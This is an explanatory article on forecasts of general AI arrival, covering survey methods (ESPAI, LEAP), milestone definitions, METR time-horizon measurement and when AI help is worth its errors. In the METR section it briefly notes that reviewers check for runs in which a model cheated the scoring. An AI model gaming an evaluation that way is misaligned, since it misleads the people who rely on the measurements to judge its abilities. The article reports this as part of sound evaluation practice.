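# When general AI will arrive, and when AI help is worth its errors: forecasts and expert judgement

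## What do "general AI" and "worth its errors" mean?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive. AI help is worth its errors if it is useful enough to justify the trouble those errors cause, and people who already use AI in their jobs have to judge whether this is true of today's systems. Experts disagree about both questions, partly because people use the same words for different things.

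### The milestones

A forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster says which event would count. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about AI "timelines", including when a system with particular abilities is built, when AI has an effect in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could happen years apart.

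Most published forecasts use one of seven milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives an exact definition of AGI from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and people with strong forecasting records. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives their wording. The Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come from the AI Futures Project, a group that builds mathematical models of AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a budget of computing power for each and also gives a one-line definition of transformative AI,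 an older and looser idea.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Cost condition | Covers physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | An AI on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | At most 5 times the cost of equivalent human labour | No |
| Transformative AI | AI has at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution | None | Any route counts |
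| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes |
| FAOL | Unaided machines could do every occupation better than human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI for coding | 5% of the company's computing power | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 1% of its computing power for directing research, on top of the coding budget | No |
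| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of US AI computing power must be enough for any tenth of the remote jobs it can do | No |

Suppose a system beats the best experts at every kind of desk work but costs ten times as much as the people it could replace. It easily has the skill that LEAP requires, but it costs twice what the panel allows, so it is not AGI in LEAP's sense. It is neither HLMI nor FAOL, for two separate reasons: it costs more than human workers, and it cannot wire a house. It is TED-AI by the one-line definition, which does not mention price, but under the fuller definition the answer depends on how many AI chips the United States has.

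An Automated Coder, the coding milestone, must run on no more than 5% of its company's computing power, whatever programmers earn. If computing is the imaginary system's only cost, it could replace a company's programmers within that limit only if the company spends at least 200 times as much on computing as on their pay. Nobody could tell from the system's abilities alone whether it would count as transformative AI, because employers might find it too expensive to use, or a few laboratories might use it to remake medicine. If its price fell to three times a worker's wage, the system would meet LEAP's definition, provided its maker sold it, but would still be far too expensive to count as HLMI.

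LEAP asks panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system is built.

Specialists also misread these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instruction for both HLMI and FAOL was "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents made the same mistake. This may partly explain why researchers date FAOL so much later than HLMI, although the two milestones sound almost alike. The gap was 56 years in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

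### What the dates mean

A careful forecast is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the possible years, usually reserving some for "much later" or "never", and publishes a few points from the distribution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) includes a forecast of this kind from each of the three for the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

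Lifland's median is January 2030, which means he thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Similarly, a 25% date means the forecaster sees a one in four chance that the event will have happened by then. For anyone preparing for an early arrival, the 10% or 25% date matters more than the median. Lifland's 10% date is two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date is more than forty years after it. Statisticians call this lopsided shape a long right tail. It is common in AI forecasts because progress can stall for decades, while arrival cannot happen before today.

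"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. LEAP asks each expert for a 50% date and reports the middle date. Grace and colleagues instead asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. Their headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

A condition attached to a forecast can move its median by years. LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the panel's median date of 2050 assumes that it does. If we treat both figures as one person's view, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The chance by 2065, the panel's 75% date, is three-quarters of 80%, or 60%. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

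The most likely single year (the mode) can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. This difference caused some confusion in 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very fast in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by then, but 2027 was still his most likely year.

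Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the dates they would expect if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major negative disruption, but the FAOL question did not. A forecast that applies only "if nothing slows progress down" leaves out the chance of a slowdown, and the forecaster may not think uninterrupted progress very likely. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 on that condition, and also sees a one-in-four chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, puts the overall probability at 45%. Mowshowitz says his own dates would move later if laboratories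 or governments agreed to slow down.

### Ability, reliability and use

People often confuse whether an AI system can do a task, how often it succeeds, and how many people use it for that task. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL concern only what machines could do. A hospital choosing software needs to know how often it succeeds, and an economist trying to explain wages needs to know how many people use AI for the work.

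In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Models have improved since. A system that fails on a quarter of such tasks can do this kind of work, but not reliably enough to be left unsupervised. For the same reason, researchers who measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, have to state a success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

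The companies that build AI models have gone furthest in using them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects their figures from November 2026: Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. These figures measure activity, not how much of the work was good or how much longer it would have taken without AI.

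In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same roundup calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions about future events, though the experts interviewed there thought AI still trailed top human forecasters on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?").

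A more intelligent model is not always more helpful, either. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, very intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and he continued to use mostly an Anthropic model. This is one reviewer's taste, but people at work make the same kind of judgement every day, and a benchmark score would not settle it for them.

### When help is worth its errors

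The usual measure of AI's help is uplift, the factor by which it speeds up a person's or a team's work. An uplift of 2x halves the time the work takes, and 1.25x cuts it by a fifth. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how long a task takes with AI when the task suits it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% answered a quarter of the usual time or less, an uplift of at least 4x, as did 59% of Anthropic's staff.

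Speedups like these overstate the gain for a whole job. If AI makes half of someone's work four times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job speeds up by only 1.6x. People also misjudge their own gains. The AI Futures Project cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which participants systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

Making workers faster also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because research needs computing power for experiments, and a quicker researcher still has to wait for the experiments to finish. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's AI development was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot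 judge how solid the estimate is, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7x and stress that this means far more than making employees 1.7x as productive.

Measures of uplift leave out errors unless someone counts them. AI help is worth its errors when the gain in time or quality outweighs the effort of finding and fixing the AI's mistakes and the harm from those that are missed. The right comparison is with what the same person would have done unaided, not with perfection, since no tool or colleague is perfect.

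In an example with invented numbers, an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a market summary without AI. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions, 15 on checking and an average of 4 on repairs, for a total of 24. One in fifty of these summaries still goes out with a wrong figure that takes ten hours to correct, which adds an average of 12 minutes per summary and brings the total to 36. Without AI, one in a hundred goes out with a wrong figure, which adds 6 minutes and brings the total to 66. AI therefore saves her 30 minutes per summary, even though it doubles her rate of serious mistakes.

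Now suppose a wrong figure leads to a hundred hours of lost time, because clients trade on it. The AI-assisted summary comes to 144 minutes and the unaided one to 120, so she should write it herself, even though the AI and its error rate are the same as before. Two professionals can use the same model, agree about how often it goes wrong, and still disagree about whether to rely on it. A better checker might make the AI worth using again, by catching more errors or catching them faster.

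The question of when general AI will arrive is tied to the question of when AI help is worth its errors, because forecasters now use measured uplift in their models. If the uplift figures leave out errors, the forecast dates will be too early. Both questions also depend on checking. Where a computer or a user can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, developers can train AI to do better and people can rely on its output with less risk.

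## When do surveyed experts and forecasters expect general AI?

Surveyed experts mostly expect general AI around the middle of this century, but their dates shift by decades with the wording of the question. In the latest large survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2042. For full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns whole occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2098. In spring 2026, a standing panel of AI specialists, economists and forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AI that only has to beat professionals at desk work, which ought to be the easiest of the three milestones.

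### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. Her team writes to people who have published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. It pays respondents about $50 each, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague so that the topic of AI risk doesn't attract or repel particular people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team contacted around 20,000 researchers in 2023 and 15% took part. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

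| Survey | Venues | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date for general AI moved 19 years earlier over eight years of surveys, mostly between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT between those two rounds is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also went from surveying two venues to six in 2023, so part of the change could come from asking different people. The next change, from 2047 to 2042, is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same.

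An older poll makes the trend less clear. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. It defined the term as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier milestone than the one ESPAI uses the term for. Even so, comparing only this poll with the latest ESPAI would suggest that expert opinion had not moved much.

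AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were almost two years old. The forecast date for HLMI had shifted earlier by five years in the fourteen months before the survey, so a survey held today could well produce an even earlier date.

### From individual answers to one date

Few of the researchers behind the 2042 figure would have named that year themselves. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers and average the curves to get the overall forecast.

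Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, repeated this work on the 2023 answers to see how much each choice matters. Replacing the gamma curve with more flexible curves that matched every answer hardly changed the combined result, even though the gamma curve can misstate individual answers. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.

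The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2060 at 2%, 5% and 95%. The mean is 34% and the median is 5%, and you can't tell from either that the group is split. Answers about FAOL were split in a similar way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones that pulled the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty.

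The published curves for 2023 have long tails as a result. The HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843. The 2843 date comes from averaging in a group of people who think full automation is extremely remote, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

The form of the question has a larger effect. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to name either a year or a probability. The median researcher asked for a year expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, or by about 2043. When asked for a probability, the median researcher gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years out, or about 2063. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

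### The gap between tasks and occupations

In every survey, the forecast date for FAOL has been much later than the one for HLMI, by 105 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap is shrinking, but it is still three times as long as the expected wait for HLMI. The two dates should nearly coincide, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. If anything, FAOL should come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

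Four differences between the questions might explain it.

The phrase "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers, including the parts of their work that no job description lists. Respondents who picture the hardest job will give a later date than those who picture typical office tasks, even though the HLMI definition covers the surgeon's tasks too. Confusion between feasibility and adoption may add to the gap.

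The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents were asked when several specific occupations would be automated. No such questions came before the HLMI question. Someone who has just given a distant date for one difficult job is unlikely to give an earlier date for all jobs together.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can explain little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In 2023 the median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Even if disruption would rule out automation altogether, respondents would have to think it about 93% likely within two decades to explain the whole gap, and hardly anyone believes that.

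Asking for years rather than probabilities shifts forecasts for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), but AI Impacts asked about each milestone both ways, and respondents expected FAOL later in both cases. Among people who named a year, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who named a probability, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

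The most likely causes are the differences in definition and question order. ESPAI can't show how much each contributes, because the two sets of questions differ in both. A survey that asked some people the FAOL question without the list of occupations would help separate the two effects.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, pools the answers with equal weight, and takes the median instead of the mean. His combined curve for 2023 reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. His midpoint is 26 years later than the famous 2047 date. He pools the answers partly because people quote whichever number they like. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

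Pooling prevents that kind of selective quotation, but it doesn't show what researchers really think. If many people misread the FAOL question, the pooled date includes their mistake. If they answered the HLMI question too quickly and thought harder about occupations, the later date deserves more than half the weight. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in using the median. His firmest recommendation is to show the spread of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60%, which is more informative than a single date such as 2047 or 2073.

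He also suggests that part of this spread may come from researchers not having settled opinions, rather than from disagreement, since a change in a question's wording can move answers by decades.

### A panel that forecasts its own vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project repeatedly questions largely the same people, so a change in its results is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than it would be if the respondents were new each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, compares experts' monthly answers with those of the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.

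Experts and superforecasters slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. In both surveys, they rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among the 264 panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

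LEAP's AGI forecast comes from its eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP asked about an AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times their cost. The experts gave an 80% chance that such an AI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

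A footnote in the institute's post gives a second definition: the first year in which a commercial AI exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet in one respect, because the AI must beat the best person rather than a very good one, but easier in another, because it sets no limit on cost. The dates, including 2050, probably refer to the longer definition, which the main text presents as part of the question.

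LEAP's panellists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI has arrived, which may differ from when it arrives. This spares the institute from having to decide the matter itself. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks most of her colleagues will need five years of evidence to accept it should answer 2045. The definition covers every desk occupation, so somebody would have to compare the AI with strong professionals in hundreds of fields before a careful panellist could vote yes. An impressive system might also win the vote while it still failed in a few occupations, which would make the dates too early. Delay seems more likely, so LEAP's dates are probably somewhat late as estimates of when the technology will arrive.

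Experts can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI more loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The poll is far too small to set against ESPAI, but it does show that experts could judge AGI to have arrived well before or after any particular definition is met.

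LEAP often asks panellists about one another, which has already caused one serious misunderstanding. An early survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled each scenario, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute then misreported this share as a 23% chance, in the experts' view, of rapid progress.

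Those two statements mean different things. If every panellist were sure that 23 out of 100 members would call progress in 2030 rapid and 77 would call it something slower, all of them would answer 23%, though none would think a majority could choose "rapid". If every panellist were instead sure that the panel would be unanimous, and saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, the average answer would also be 23%. The blogger titotal was among the readers who pointed out the error, and later published a full breakdown of it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the wording, according to an update quoted under its *Introducing LEAP*.

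The AGI question is better built. It asks for the probability of a majority, so 80% really is a probability, though of a vote.

### Dates that don't fit together

LEAP's experts date AGI eight years later than ESPAI's researchers date HLMI, even though AGI should come first and LEAP's experts answered more than a year later, after much further progress. HLMI is the more demanding milestone because it adds physical work and a much stricter limit on cost. A world with HLMI would almost certainly also have AGI in LEAP's sense, provided somebody sold it.

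The time needed to win a vote could explain some of this difference. So could LEAP's membership, which includes economists and policy researchers who may see more obstacles than people who build AI. ESPAI also averages respondents' whole curves, while LEAP reports the median date. Even with these explanations, the 2042 and 2050 dates are not interchangeable, because they come from different people answering different questions.

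LEAP's results contain a similar puzzle. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or above on Silver's scale by 2040, meaning an impact at least comparable to that of agriculture. This is roughly what other forecasters call transformative AI. But the AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%) that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it can match professionals in every desk job, or at least before their colleagues agree that it can.

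Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, uses a different milestone. Its best-known question about general AI, which opened in 2020, asks when a single system will pass four tests. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The question sets no economic condition, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. An AI that replaced every accountant in the world would not count if it couldn't assemble the model car. A Metaculus date therefore can't be used to check a date from LEAP or ESPAI.

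### Who answers, and how much they know about the future

Researchers at leading AI companies have the closest view of the technology, but Portfolio notes that ESPAI's authors think the survey probably underrepresents them. AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and these companies have published less and less at the venues it uses.

AI company staff expect faster progress than most people do. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's employees thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. This comparison with the public doesn't show how far the staff differ from AI researchers at universities. Still, including more company staff would surely make the survey's dates earlier.

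Including more company researchers might not make the survey's forecasts much earlier. Suppose they made up an extra tenth of the sample, and all of them gave HLMI a 95% chance by 2042. The average for that year would rise from 50% to 54.5%. The 2023 curve climbs by about two percentage points a year before its midpoint, so a similar curve would shift two or three years earlier. Better sampling alone can't reconcile the survey with people who expect general AI before 2030. That would require giving company researchers' opinions more weight than other people's. They have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a good reason to do so. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for these jobs, and many company researchers have a financial stake in it.

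The 10% response rate also raises the worry that people with unusual opinions were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned alarmist. AI Impacts replies that large surveys commonly get about this rate, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that the risk figure was not produced by worried researchers, but weaker evidence about the forecast dates, which could have a separate bias.

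Known biases could make the surveyed dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI sooner, so a fuller sample of them would make the date slightly earlier. All these effects look small compared with the twenty-year gap between answers to the two forms of the HLMI question.

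Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing when it will reach a given level, because a researcher may understand one method very well and have no special insight into investment, chip supply or the work of other laboratories. Grace concedes that individual predictions vary so widely that most of them must be far off, although the group's combined judgement could still be good. She defends the survey by arguing that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but not a reason to plan around 2042 in particular.

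Superforecasters and experts differ by only three years on when AGI will arrive, so forecasting skill seems to make little difference to the date. Relative to the time remaining, they differ more on when an AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters may be right, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a track record of forecasting general AI, and few people have one for forecasting anything 25 years ahead.

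Results so far don't show which forecasters to trust about general AI. Before the survey closed, one model had come close to the task length that LEAP's experts expected by the end of 2026, which suggests that the panel was too cautious about the near term. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's models and still differ by decades about general AI, because they disagree about what it will require beyond high benchmark scores. More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll, for instance, thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

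## How are arrival dates calculated from trends and models?

A forecaster can calculate an arrival date by choosing a quantity that grows at a known rate, deciding how large it must be for the milestone, and counting the years until it gets there. For a long time that quantity was computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when anyone could afford the computing needed to train a transformative AI. She estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. Thirty years of that comes to about 10^24 calculations, her lowest anchor for the computing required. Her highest, 10^41, covers all the brains in evolutionary history, and the others scale up from artificial neural networks. She weighted the anchors, then projected how cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger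 budgets would bring the training within reach of the largest project. Her median date was around 2050.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept the idea of a training requirement and added a feedback effect, in which AI that can do part of the research on chips and software speeds up the rest. His best guess was that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

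Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so her forecast depended heavily on how she weighted them. By 2025 forecasters could instead use a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Most calculated forecasts now start from measurements of what AI can do, and the most detailed ones have kept Davidson's feedback loop.

### How METR measures a time horizon

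METR measures an AI's ability in hours of human work, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Each AI model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

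Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter.

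According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These two points fix the whole curve, with b at about 0.8. The curve predicts 26% success on eight-hour tasks and a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

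A model with a 50% success rate overall can have very different success rates on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group.

METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. A straight line means a constant doubling time. In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months and found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

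### Current horizons and their error bars

The table's figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The latest result comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
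| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

Estimates of the longer horizons are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could reveal the limit of its ability. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

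Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. Only five of those 31 times were measured, and the rest are estimates. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

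*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI did worse when the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

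### Benchmark tasks and real work

An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. METR measures task length by timing people who are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often need much less time. The tasks have clear goals and rarely involve other people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that the human times are weak evidence because METR drew them from a very small and biased sample of its peers.

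AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own researchers' tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these rates to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A forecast from general benchmark scores would give hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

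OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months or so. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but they suggest that the agents got much better at long tasks while hardly becoming more reliable on short ones. On METR's tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

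Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. Forecasters have also used this figure to predict coding automation.

### Extending the line

Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The longest horizon in spring 2026 was about 3.1 hours, so reaching the target takes a 645-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives after 37 months, in spring 2029; at seven months each, it arrives after 65 months, in autumn 2031. The starting value matters less than the doubling time. Naam gives four hours for the leading model of that spring, Claude Mythos Preview, which would bring both dates forward by less than three months.

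The starting point for real work is very different, at 16 minutes. Reaching a working year from there takes 12.9 doublings, or 51 months at four months per doubling. If the 80% horizon in real work grows only as slowly as the OpenAI curves suggest, it would take about 20 years.

The doubling time depends on the trend's starting year. METR calculated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, 9.3 doublings would take 60, 40 and 27 months respectively, so the same data can support a date in 2028 or 2031.

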